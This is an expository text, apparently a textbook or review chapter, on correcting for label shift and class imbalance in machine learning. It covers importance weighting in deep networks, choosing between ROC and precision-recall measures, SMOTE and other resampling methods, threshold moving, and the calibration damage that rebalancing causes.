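Weighting sometimes adds more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) predicted students' mathematics scores in a target group whose true scores were available for checking. Every weighted model did worse than the unweighted one. With raw weights based on all the recorded characteristics, the models' intervals contained the true score only 38% of the time. Limiting extreme weights and using only characteristics that predicted the outcome raised this to 89%, still below the unweighted model's coverage. The shift was moderate and the model flexible, so weights would be expected to help little under Tian's argument.

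### Correcting for label shift without new labels

Under label shift, the weight of an example depends only on its label, and an analyst who knows the new label shares doesn't even need to retrain. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}\,P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x).$$

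The sign $\propto$ means that the results need rescaling so that they add up to 1. For the coughing patient in August, the model gave a 0.9% probability of pneumonia. When prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, the formula multiplies this by 50 and the probability of no pneumonia by 0.95/0.999. After rescaling, the probability of pneumonia is 32%, which is the correct figure for January.

The new class shares are usually unknown, but unlabelled deployment cases are enough to estimate them. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of wolves and huskies assigns a 90% probability of "wolf" to nine in ten wolves and one in ten huskies, and a 10% probability to the rest. If 20% of the animals at a new site are wolves, 26% of the photographs get the higher probability.

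Saerens and colleagues use the EM algorithm, a general method for estimating two sets of unknowns in turn. It starts with the class shares in the training data, here 50% wolves. It corrects each photograph's probability using the current shares, averages the corrected probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. The estimated share of wolves goes from 50% to 31%, 24%, 22% and 21%, and settles at 20%.

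Lipton and colleagues propose black-box shift estimation, which uses only the classifier's decisions.

1. Train a classifier on half of the labelled data.
2. On the other half, count how often it makes each prediction for each true label. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled deployment cases and record the share of each prediction.
4. Find the label shares that would produce those predictions.
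5. Divide these by the training shares to get the weights, and retrain with them.

In the example, the share of wolves $q$ must satisfy $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.26$, which gives $q = 0.2$. Wolves get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and huskies 1.6. The method works because label shift leaves the classifier's error rates within each class unchanged. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it must predict "wolf" at different rates for the two species, or the equation has no unique solution.

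The EM method requires reasonably good probabilities, but may use the data better when they are available. Saerens and colleagues compared it with an older confusion-matrix method on artificial data with two classes, which had equal shares in the training data and unequal shares in the test data. When the true share of one class was 10%, the EM estimate was 14.7% and the confusion-matrix estimate was 18.1%. Correcting the classifier's outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. When the shares were the same in training and testing, the correction made almost no difference.

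Lipton and colleagues worry more about that last case. They advise correcting a model only when a test finds a shift. Their test compares the classifier's predictions on held-out training data with its predictions on deployment data. When half of the fives were missing from a training set of handwritten digits, this test detected the shift more reliably than one that compared the images directly.

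They also recommend their method as one of the first things to try when the label-shift assumption fails, which seems optimistic. Suppose the share of wolves at the new site is still 20%, but there is more snow and the classifier now misclassifies 20% of huskies as wolves instead of 10%. It will label 34% of photographs as wolves. The equation will then give 30% as the share of wolves, and there is no way to detect the mistake from the predictions alone.

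### Why the weights fade in deep networks

The derivation of importance weighting assumes a fixed classifier, but training selects the classifier. An overparameterized model can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, and the loss then stays close to zero even when multiplied by a weight of 256.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%). The effect of the weights also faded in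 BERT when it was trained to classify whether two sentences had the same meaning, but this took over 100 passes, and practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded on CIFAR-10.

A one-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose that the nearest wolf is at 0 and the nearest husky at 10 on some scale, and that a classifier puts its boundary at $b$ between them. Its score for an animal is the distance from the boundary multiplied by a steepness $s$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls roughly as $e^{-\text{score}}$ for examples that are well on the correct side. If the wolf has weight $w$, the total loss is

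$$w\,e^{-sb} + e^{-s(10-b)},$$

which is lowest at $b = 5 + \ln(w)/(2s)$. With a weight of 256, the boundary is at 7.8 when $s = 1$, at 5.3 when $s = 10$ and at 5.03 when $s = 100$. Once both animals are on the correct side, a steeper score always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing $s$ and the boundary drifts back to the midpoint. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason why weights cannot move it: a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the same example, and copies do not change where the nearest examples are.

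The drift can be very slow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove for linear models that a bound on the remaining distance shrinks as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving the bound therefore means squaring the number of steps. They also show that weights have a lasting effect on any part of the data that the model cannot separate. The problem is thus specific to models that fit all their examples and then keep training for a long time.

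### Ways to make the weights count

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. Lipton and colleagues trained for only ten passes when they corrected for label shift on CIFAR-10, whereas Byrd and Lipton found that the test accuracy of some networks takes up to 200 passes to settle. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) follows a small network as it learns four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it could tell all four apart by about step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training with or without weights ends at the same solution, and only the order of learning differs.

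L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restores some of the effect of weighting because it keeps $s$ from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not help. They are uneasy about relying on the L2 penalty. In the example, the correct importance weight no longer guarantees the correct boundary, because a weight of 256 puts the boundary at 7.8 or 5.3 depending on where the penalty stops $s$.

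Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. With a loss that falls as 1/score rather than exponentially, the best boundary in the example is at 9.4 for every value of $s$, so the weight's effect never fades. On image data with a label shift or a spurious feature, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. However, the simple argument for choosing the weights no longer applies. Under their theory for linear models, the weight should be the cube of the usual one, so a class that is ten times too rare would get a weight of 1,000.

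Another option is to retrain only a network's last layer, on fresh examples that this layer cannot fit perfectly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, find that weights work here but must be larger than usual. If 20% of examples belong to the rare class, their usual weight is 80/20 = 4. With one feature for every five examples, the paper's formula gives 7. With two or more features for every five examples, no finite weight equalizes the two classes' error rates. The formula assumes idealized data, but the larger weight clearly helped on celebrity portraits when they retrained on only 20 examples.

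Zhao and Thrampoulidis used a three-layer network, and Stromberg and colleagues weighted only the last layer of a larger one, so neither result settles how weighting affects a large network trained from scratch. If such a network sees each example only once or twice, it may never fit them all, and the argument that the effect of weighting fades would not apply.

Weighting is still valid for testing, because the classifier is fixed, as the derivation requires, and its losses on held-out examples are not close to zero. An analyst can therefore weight a biased test set to estimate accuracy in deployment, even if weighting did nothing for training, as long as positivity holds and the effective sample size is large enough.

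### Weighting or collecting more data

Suppose the photographers take 400 more pictures of wolves without snow and 400 more of huskies on snow. With these 800 new pictures, each cell holds 450, and all 1,800 photographs can have the same weight. If they instead kept photographing as before and relied on weights, they would need 4,000 new pictures, for a total of 5,000, to reach an effective sample size of 1,800.

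New data also solve problems that weights cannot. They can fill an empty cell, and they give an overparameterized network new examples to fit. These examples move the maximum-margin boundary, which extra copies of old ones would not do. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton made one class rarer by removing examples, the network's predictions changed, and weighting the loss did not change them back.

When the people collecting training data don't know how common each class will be in deployment, Lipton and colleagues advise gathering equal numbers from each class and correcting for label shift later. This keeps the weights small, which matters because the error of Lipton and colleagues' estimate grows with the size of the weights. With two equal classes, no weight can exceed 2, whereas a class that makes up 5% of the training data could need a weight of 20.

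Weighting is still the only choice when the missing cases are in the past or are too rare or expensive to find. Targeted collection can also introduce its own bias if the new cases aren't typical of their cell. If all 400 new pictures of wolves without snow came from one zoo, the zoo's fence would become a spurious feature.

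## What class imbalance does to training and to measurement

Reweighting or collecting new data can make a sample match the population a classifier will be used on, but a disease that is rare in that population will also be rare in the sample. This rarity makes classifiers harder to evaluate and sometimes harder to train.

### The accuracy paradox

In 2000 Nitesh Chawla, then a graduate student, trained a basic decision tree to find cancerous pixels in mammograms. It was about 97% accurate, which pleased him until he noticed that 97.68% of the examples were normal. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) describes the data, which had 10,923 normal examples and 260 of the rare class. Calling every pixel normal would have been more accurate than his tree without finding any cancer. Fernández, García and colleagues (2018), who include Chawla, recount in *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced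 Data* how this experience led to SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class.

A screening test shows the same paradox. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have a disease, and that a classifier flags 90% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
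| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 people, so its accuracy is 94.95%. A classifier that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, because only 100 of them are ill. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed illness and a false alarm, even though a missed cancer goes untreated while a false alarm leads to more tests.

### What each measure hides

Three common measures each use only part of the table.

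| Measure | Meaning | In the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of ill people flagged | 90/100 = 90% | False alarms |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people not flagged | 9,405/9,900 = 95% | Missed patients |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who are ill | 90/585 = 15.4% | Missed patients |

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one class, so they stay the same when only prevalence changes. This makes them easy to carry over to another population under label shift, but they don't show how many false alarms there are for each detected case. With 99 healthy people for every patient, a classifier with 95% specificity produces about five false alarms per detected case, even if it detects every patient.

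Precision shows this directly, but it depends on the prevalence $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

If half of the people were ill, the same classifier would have a precision of 94.7%. Measuring precision on a test set with classes of equal size would therefore make this screening test look far better than it is.

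Measures that combine two of these numbers can also disagree. In the example, the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, is 92%, but the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, is only 26%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found that 41 of 71 studies of imbalanced data reported the G-mean, more than any other measure, although it ignores precision.

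### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Lowering the decision threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random patient scores higher than a random healthy person. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it equals the prevalence for random guessing.

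Many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve for rare classes. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive cases (those in the class of interest) and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one threshold, it found 500 of the positives, with 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Both results are the same point on the ROC curve, but precision fell from about 75% to 25%.

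They also tested five tools for finding microRNA genes on data from a worm's genome, where only 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. The tool with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of just 0.054. The best precision-recall area, 0.106, came from a tool with a ROC area of 0.772.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. In their simulations, a classifier's ROC area stayed the same whether positives made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the data, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. They argue that the ROC curve hides no information, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from a point on the curve. If only the highest-scoring cases matter, they suggest measuring the ROC area up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. Precision-recall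 areas are not comparable between data sets with different prevalence, and subtracting or dividing by the prevalence does not fix this.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the two areas differ in which errors they penalize most. Let $t$ be the score of a random positive case and $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of negatives that score higher. Then

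$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(t)],$$

$$\text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

The second formula divides by the share of all cases that score above $t$, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more. Suppose a healthy person ranks first and a patient second. Swapping them raises the precision at that patient's position from 50% to 100%. If the last of 100 patients ranks 1,000th, moving that patient up one place raises the precision there only from 10% to 10.01%. Both changes improve the ROC area by the same amount.

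McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the ROC area for cancer screening, where the main danger is missing a low-scoring patient, and the precision-recall area for choosing a few molecules for expensive trials. They also warn that selecting models by precision-recall area can favour groups in which the condition is more common. In a simulation where prevalence was 5% in one group and 1% in the other, selecting this way improved the ranking mainly in the first group. The effect was milder on real data, where the groups differed less in prevalence.

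Their search found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. The advice still appears in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area because a small false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. That is a good reason for a paper that aims to limit the share of false alarms among detections, but it does not justify a general rule.

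Both sides of the debate over ROC and precision-recall areas have the arithmetic right. The ROC area is better for comparing how well a model ranks cases across data sets with different prevalence. But a hospital considering a screening test needs to know the test's precision and sensitivity at the hospital's own prevalence and threshold, which neither area provides.

### Why an accurate model may never predict the rare class

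A classifier that minimizes the number of errors predicts "ill" only when the probability of illness is above 50%. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of illness are the odds before seeing the features, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common those features are among the ill than among the healthy. The probability exceeds 50% only if

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{ill})}{P(x \mid \text{healthy})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

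With a 50% threshold and 1% prevalence, a classifier should predict "ill" only if a person's features are more than 99 times as common among the ill as among the healthy. In the screening example, flags are only 18 times as common among the ill (90% versus 5%). A perfectly calibrated model that used only the flag would give flagged people a 15.4% chance of illness and everyone else 0.1%. It would never predict "ill," even though its probabilities are correct.

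Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) give a more extreme case in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*. Their example has one feature, which follows a normal distribution in the rare class and a much heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution in the common class. When 1% of cases are in the rare class, the error-minimizing classifier never predicts that class unless the centres of the two distributions are at least about 8.7 rare-class standard deviations apart.

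The right threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed patient, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. For someone with probability $p$ of being ill, flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_{FP}$ and not flagging has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

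If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is the usual 50%. If missing a patient is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so people with a 15.4% chance of illness should be flagged. Counting a false alarm as 1, the total harm from the screening test is then 495 + 10 × 20 = 695, compared with 100 × 20 = 2,000 for flagging nobody. The two options are equally harmful when missing a patient is 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Prevalence does not appear in the threshold because the probability $p$ already includes it. The formula therefore works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated for the population where the model is used.

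Sometimes the number of available follow-up tests sets the threshold instead. If the hospital can examine only 200 of the 585 flagged people and picks them at random, it will find about 31 of the 100 patients. Fraiman and Fraiman propose a measure that counts only detections a user can act on, which here gives 31% instead of 90%. Examining the 200 people with the highest scores would usually find more patients.

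### Rarity, overlap and scattered subclasses

Changing the threshold cannot help if a model has not learned to give ill people higher scores than healthy ones. Often the data contain too few ill people for it to learn from. Suppose the data include only five ill people and record 100 irrelevant features, each of which occurs independently in half of all people. The chance that all five ill people share a given feature is 1/32, so on average they will all share about three. With 50 ill people, even one such shared feature would be extremely unlikely.

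Intharah and colleagues checked 238 two-class tasks that researchers had used to test SMOTE and related methods. In 160 of them, the rare class had fewer than ten examples per feature. The apparent imbalance problem on these tasks may therefore be a shortage of examples.

Overlap is a different problem, in which ill and healthy people have the same recorded features. More examples would make the estimated probabilities more accurate, but telling these people apart would require new features. Overlap is also why the best prediction depends on prevalence. If some combination of features occurred only in ill people, it would indicate illness with certainty at any prevalence.

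Intharah and colleagues used an index to measure how mixed the rare class was with the common one. Even among tasks without small samples, many outliers or scattered subclasses, the index ranged from 0 to 0.84. It tended to rise with the ratio between the classes, but the rank correlation was only 0.25, so the ratio, which most papers report, is a poor guide to how mixed the classes are. Most of these tasks are small tables with few features, so the result may not extend to images or text.

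A rare class can also consist of scattered subclasses, which researchers call small disjuncts. If 95 of the 100 patients have the usual form of a disease and five have an unusual one, a model has only five examples to learn the unusual form from. A sensitivity of 95% could mean that it misses all five. Intharah and colleagues found signs of small disjuncts in 33 of the 238 tasks.

### When the ratio itself matters

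Consider three data sets: one with 100 ill and 9,900 healthy people, one with 100 of each, and one with 10,000 ill and 990,000 healthy people. The second is balanced, but it contains no more information about the illness than the first and much less about healthy people. The third has the same ratio as the first but 100 times as many ill people. If the model is flexible and trains well, and its decision threshold reflects how harmful each kind of error is, the third data set is clearly the best, although it is as imbalanced as the first.

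The number of rare cases also limits how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. A random test set of 1,000 people contains about ten patients, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 100 patients, the standard error is 3 points, however many healthy people the test set includes.

The class ratio itself does harm when a model is too simple to fit both classes. ERM then leaves errors on the rare class because they add little to the average loss. The ratio also matters when training stops early. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment, a network trained with an unweighted loss learned to separate the common digits long before the rare ones. Neural networks usually train on small batches of examples, and at 1% prevalence, 72% of random batches of 32 contain no rare case.

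Labelling errors are another reason. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the 9,900 healthy people as ill, they add 99 false patients to the 100 real ones. The same error rate among 100 healthy people would add only one.

### Many rare classes at once

Large image collections often have a few very common classes, called the head, and many rare ones, called the tail. Long-tailed recognition is the task of learning to classify both well. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) explains that head classes supply more images, appear in more batches and contribute more gradients, which training uses to adjust the network. As a result, the classifier's weights, and often its confidence, reflect how common each class was in training.

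For example, suppose a network must distinguish ten species using 10,000 photographs, including 5,000 of the most common species and 10 of the rarest. It initially gives each species a probability of 10%. With cross-entropy loss, each photograph of a species pushes the constant term in that species' score up in proportion to 1 minus its predicted probability, and each photograph of another species pushes it down in proportion to that probability. For the rarest species, the total upward push is 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the total downward push is 9,990 × 0.1 = 999. For the most common, the totals are 4,500 up and 500 down.

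The upward and downward pushes on a species' score balance when its average predicted probability equals its share of the photographs, which is 0.1% for the rarest species. The network can reach this point before it has learned what the rare species looks like. Frequent upward pushes can also lengthen a common species' weight vector, which raises its score on any image whose features roughly match that vector.

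Overall accuracy can hide the resulting errors, so researchers often report accuracy separately for classes with many, a medium number and few training images.

The gap can remain even when training corrects for it. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) lists results for four such methods on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs. With networks trained from scratch, three methods were about 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate on tail classes than on head classes. The fourth was about 65% accurate on both. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition to classify chest X-rays from several medical centres, every team's model did substantially worse on rare diseases than on common ones. The rarest group contained diseases found in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

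Pretraining on other images seems to help. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained network on iNaturalist, and its best tail accuracy, 85.40%, was almost the same as its best overall accuracy, 85.44%. Pretraining may have taught the network features that it could not have learned from a few photographs of each rare species. However, the network and the correction for imbalance also differed from those of the earlier methods, so comparing the results does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

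In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained models on 3.7 million photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in North America. More than half of the photographs belonged to one class. Their best model reached 99.40% accuracy on the standard test set, but its predictions for rare species failed when conditions differed greatly from those in training. Shortcuts may contribute to such failures. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) argues that scarce data make shortcuts unusually consistent and easy to learn.

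## Resampling, class weights and thresholds for rare classes

When a classifier misses a rare class, many practitioners rebalance the training data so that both classes count equally. Others leave the data unchanged and lower the decision threshold. The table shows what five common methods do to a training set of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
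| Random undersampling | Discards random healthy people | 100 ill, 100 healthy |
| Random oversampling | Copies random ill people | 9,900 ill (about 99 copies of each), 9,900 healthy |
| SMOTE | Adds artificial ill people | 100 ill, 9,800 artificial, 9,900 healthy |
| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on ill people | 100 ill with a weight of 99, 9,900 healthy |
| Threshold moving | Flags people at a lower probability, such as 1% instead of 50% | Training data unchanged |

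Random oversampling and class weights have nearly the same effect on the average loss, since giving an example a weight of 99 is equivalent to including 99 copies of it. Undersampling makes training faster, but if the rare class is 1% of the data, balancing the classes this way discards 98% of the data.

### How SMOTE creates examples

SMOTE, the method that Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, places each new example between two real ones. It takes an example $x_i$ from the rare class, finds its five nearest neighbours in that class, picks one of them, $x_j$, at random, and draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The new example is

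$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i).$$

Suppose a 50-year-old patient has a systolic blood pressure of 120, and the chosen neighbour is 60 with a pressure of 140. If $\lambda = 0.3$, the artificial patient has an age of 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 53 and a pressure of 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 126. SMOTE labels this patient ill. Balancing the data in the table takes 98 artificial patients for each real ill patient.

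Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, explain that SMOTE's new points vary more than copies would, so a model may be less prone to overfitting them. But SMOTE assumes that a point between two patients describes a plausible patient. Interpolating between a smoker and a non-smoker can give a patient who is 30% a smoker, and a variant for mixed numerical and categorical data is designed to avoid this. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that interpolated laboratory values can also form combinations that no real patient could have.

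The artificial patients also vary less than real ones. If $x_j$ were a random member of the class, independent of $x_i$, the new points would have 2/3 of the original variance, because that is the average of $(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2$. Choosing near neighbours reduces this shrinkage when there are few features, but with many features the nearest neighbours are often not much closer than other patients in the class. Intharah and colleagues cite experiments by Blagus and Lusa (2013) in which SMOTE did little to improve most classifiers on such data and did worse than random undersampling.

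Interpolation also creates a privacy risk. If three records in a released data set lie on one line, the middle one is almost certainly artificial. According to Intharah and colleagues, Ganev and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to separate all the real records from the artificial ones, so data sets enlarged with SMOTE are not anonymous.

### Undoing a changed class ratio

A model trained on rebalanced data learns probabilities for a population in which half of the people are ill. Bayes' theorem can convert them back. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $\pi'$ the prevalence in the rebalanced training data and $p'$ the model's output. In terms of odds, the theorem gives

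$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{ill})}{P(x \mid \text{healthy})}.$$

Random undersampling and oversampling only create a label shift, so the likelihood ratio stays the same and just the first factor needs replacing:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p'}{1-p'} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}.$$

Suppose half the patients in the training data were ill, but the true prevalence is 1%. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9. Multiplying by 0.01/0.99 gives odds of 0.091, which is a probability of 8.3%. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1%, and the output must reach 0.99 for the probability of illness to reach 50%.

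This is the label-shift correction of Saerens and colleagues for two classes with known shares. Flagging people whose predicted risk is above 50% after balancing is the same as flagging those above 1% on the true scale. By the threshold formula, this is right only if missing a patient is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Someone who balances the classes and keeps the 50% threshold therefore assumes that ratio of harms, usually without meaning to.

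*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a plug-in correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In its simulations and in data from a stroke trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated.

### Where rebalancing helps

The largest independent benchmark, Kovács (2019), tested 85 oversamplers on 104 data sets with four kinds of classifier, and its results favour oversampling. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the mean area under the ROC curve from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The choice of oversampler mattered much less, since the best one for each classifier scored only 0.003 to 0.009 higher than SMOTE.

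Rebalancing can improve how such classifiers rank cases. Training a decision tree often includes pruning, which removes branches that do too little to reduce errors. If pruning removes every branch that identifies ill people, the tree gives everyone the same score, and its ROC area is 0.5. With balanced data those branches prevent more errors, so pruning keeps them. A nearest-neighbour classifier scores a person by the share of ill people among the closest training examples. When illness is rare, most patients have no ill neighbours and tie with most healthy people at zero. Adding artificial patients breaks some of these ties.

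Kovács did not test strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) did test strong classifiers and, according to Intharah and colleagues, concluded that balancing helps weak classifiers but not strong ones. A 2026 benchmark by Liu and Luo compared more than 40 methods on 57 data sets and found that none was best everywhere. In that benchmark, resampling was more competitive on tasks with several classes than on tasks with two.

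### Rebalancing mostly moves the threshold

Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE against no resampling with six kinds of classifier on 106 data sets, making 636 comparisons. How often SMOTE did better depended on the performance measure.

| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC area | 49.7% |
| Precision-recall area | 34.3% |

The first two measures depend on the decision threshold and the last two do not. This suggests that SMOTE usually changes how many cases a classifier flags, but much less often changes how well it ranks them.

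As an idealized example, suppose a test score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with a mean of 0 for healthy people and 2 for ill people, and that 1% of people are ill. A correct model gives a probability of illness above 50% only when the score exceeds 3.3. Balancing the classes before training moves this boundary to 1, midway between the two means.

| | Original data, 50% threshold | Balanced data, 50% threshold | Original data, 1% threshold |
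|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 10% | 84% | 84% |
| Specificity | 99.95% | 84% | 84% |
| G-mean | 31% | 84% | 84% |
| Precision | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| ROC area | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Balancing raises the G-mean from 31% to 84% without making the test more informative, and changing the threshold has exactly the same effect. In this example, the midpoint is the threshold that gives the highest possible G-mean. Intharah and colleagues point out that this makes the G-mean especially favourable to resampling.

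With strong classifiers, the simpler remedy of tuning a threshold on the training data beat SMOTE even in G-mean, by a median of 0.039 with random forests and 0.040 with gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. Class weights and SMOTE gave similar results. SMOTE still helped on some data. With gradient boosting, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve by more than 0.01, compared with no resampling, in 10 of 30 groups of related tasks and lowered it by more than 0.01 in 5.

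These results seem to conflict with the many papers reporting that a new version of SMOTE works better, but those papers rarely compared it with class weights or threshold moving. Of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, one included class weights and three included threshold moving. In 35, the researchers chose settings using results on the evaluation data, which favours whichever method they adjusted the most. When Intharah and colleagues reran nine simple variants on 42 tasks, the median difference from SMOTE was never more than 0.002 in either area.

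Kovács's higher averages can be consistent with SMOTE giving a higher ROC area in only half of the comparisons. His classifiers were mostly weaker, and a few large gains can raise an average even if SMOTE gives worse results on many data sets. Oversampling is therefore worth trying with a single decision tree, while someone using a boosted ensemble should tune the threshold first.

### The damage to predicted probabilities

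Rebalancing changes a model's probabilities, while moving a threshold does not. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this change with logistic regression on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. The models used each woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths in it.

All the models had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.79 to 0.80, with or without rebalancing. At the 50% threshold, the unbalanced models detected about 30% of malignant tumours and had a specificity of 96%. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to around 76%. Lowering the unbalanced models' threshold to 19.2%, the prevalence in the training data, had much the same effect.

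The rebalanced models strongly overestimated the risk of cancer. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this error with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the logarithm of the predicted odds to make the predictions right on average. The intercept was about 0.05 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The formula for a changed class ratio gives an intercept of ln(0.192/0.808) = −1.44, so the changed ratio explains nearly all of the error.

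Such an error can lead to unnecessary surgery. Suppose a doctor refers women to a specialist surgeon if their risk is at least 30%. With a model trained on balanced data, an output of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, so the doctor would refer many women whose risk is far below 30%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit of such decisions, which is the number of true positives minus a penalty for each false positive. At thresholds of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better.

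The same study simulated 24 situations with different prevalences, sample sizes and numbers of features. Rebalancing never raised the median ROC area, and undersampling often lowered it, particularly with few events and many features.

The result might not have held for models more complex than logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing four resampling methods against no correction for six algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees. In all 18 simulated situations, the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones.

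Andersen and colleagues tested resampling on ten real clinical data sets with 605,842 patients and prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. They compared models trained on the original data with models trained after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE had balanced the classes 1:1. The typical change in ROC area was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080 (higher is worse).

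In their data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, a boosted-tree model had a Brier score of 0.027 without resampling and 0.184 after undersampling. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038. The area under the ROC curve was 0.83 in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at that number would have missed the difference between the models.

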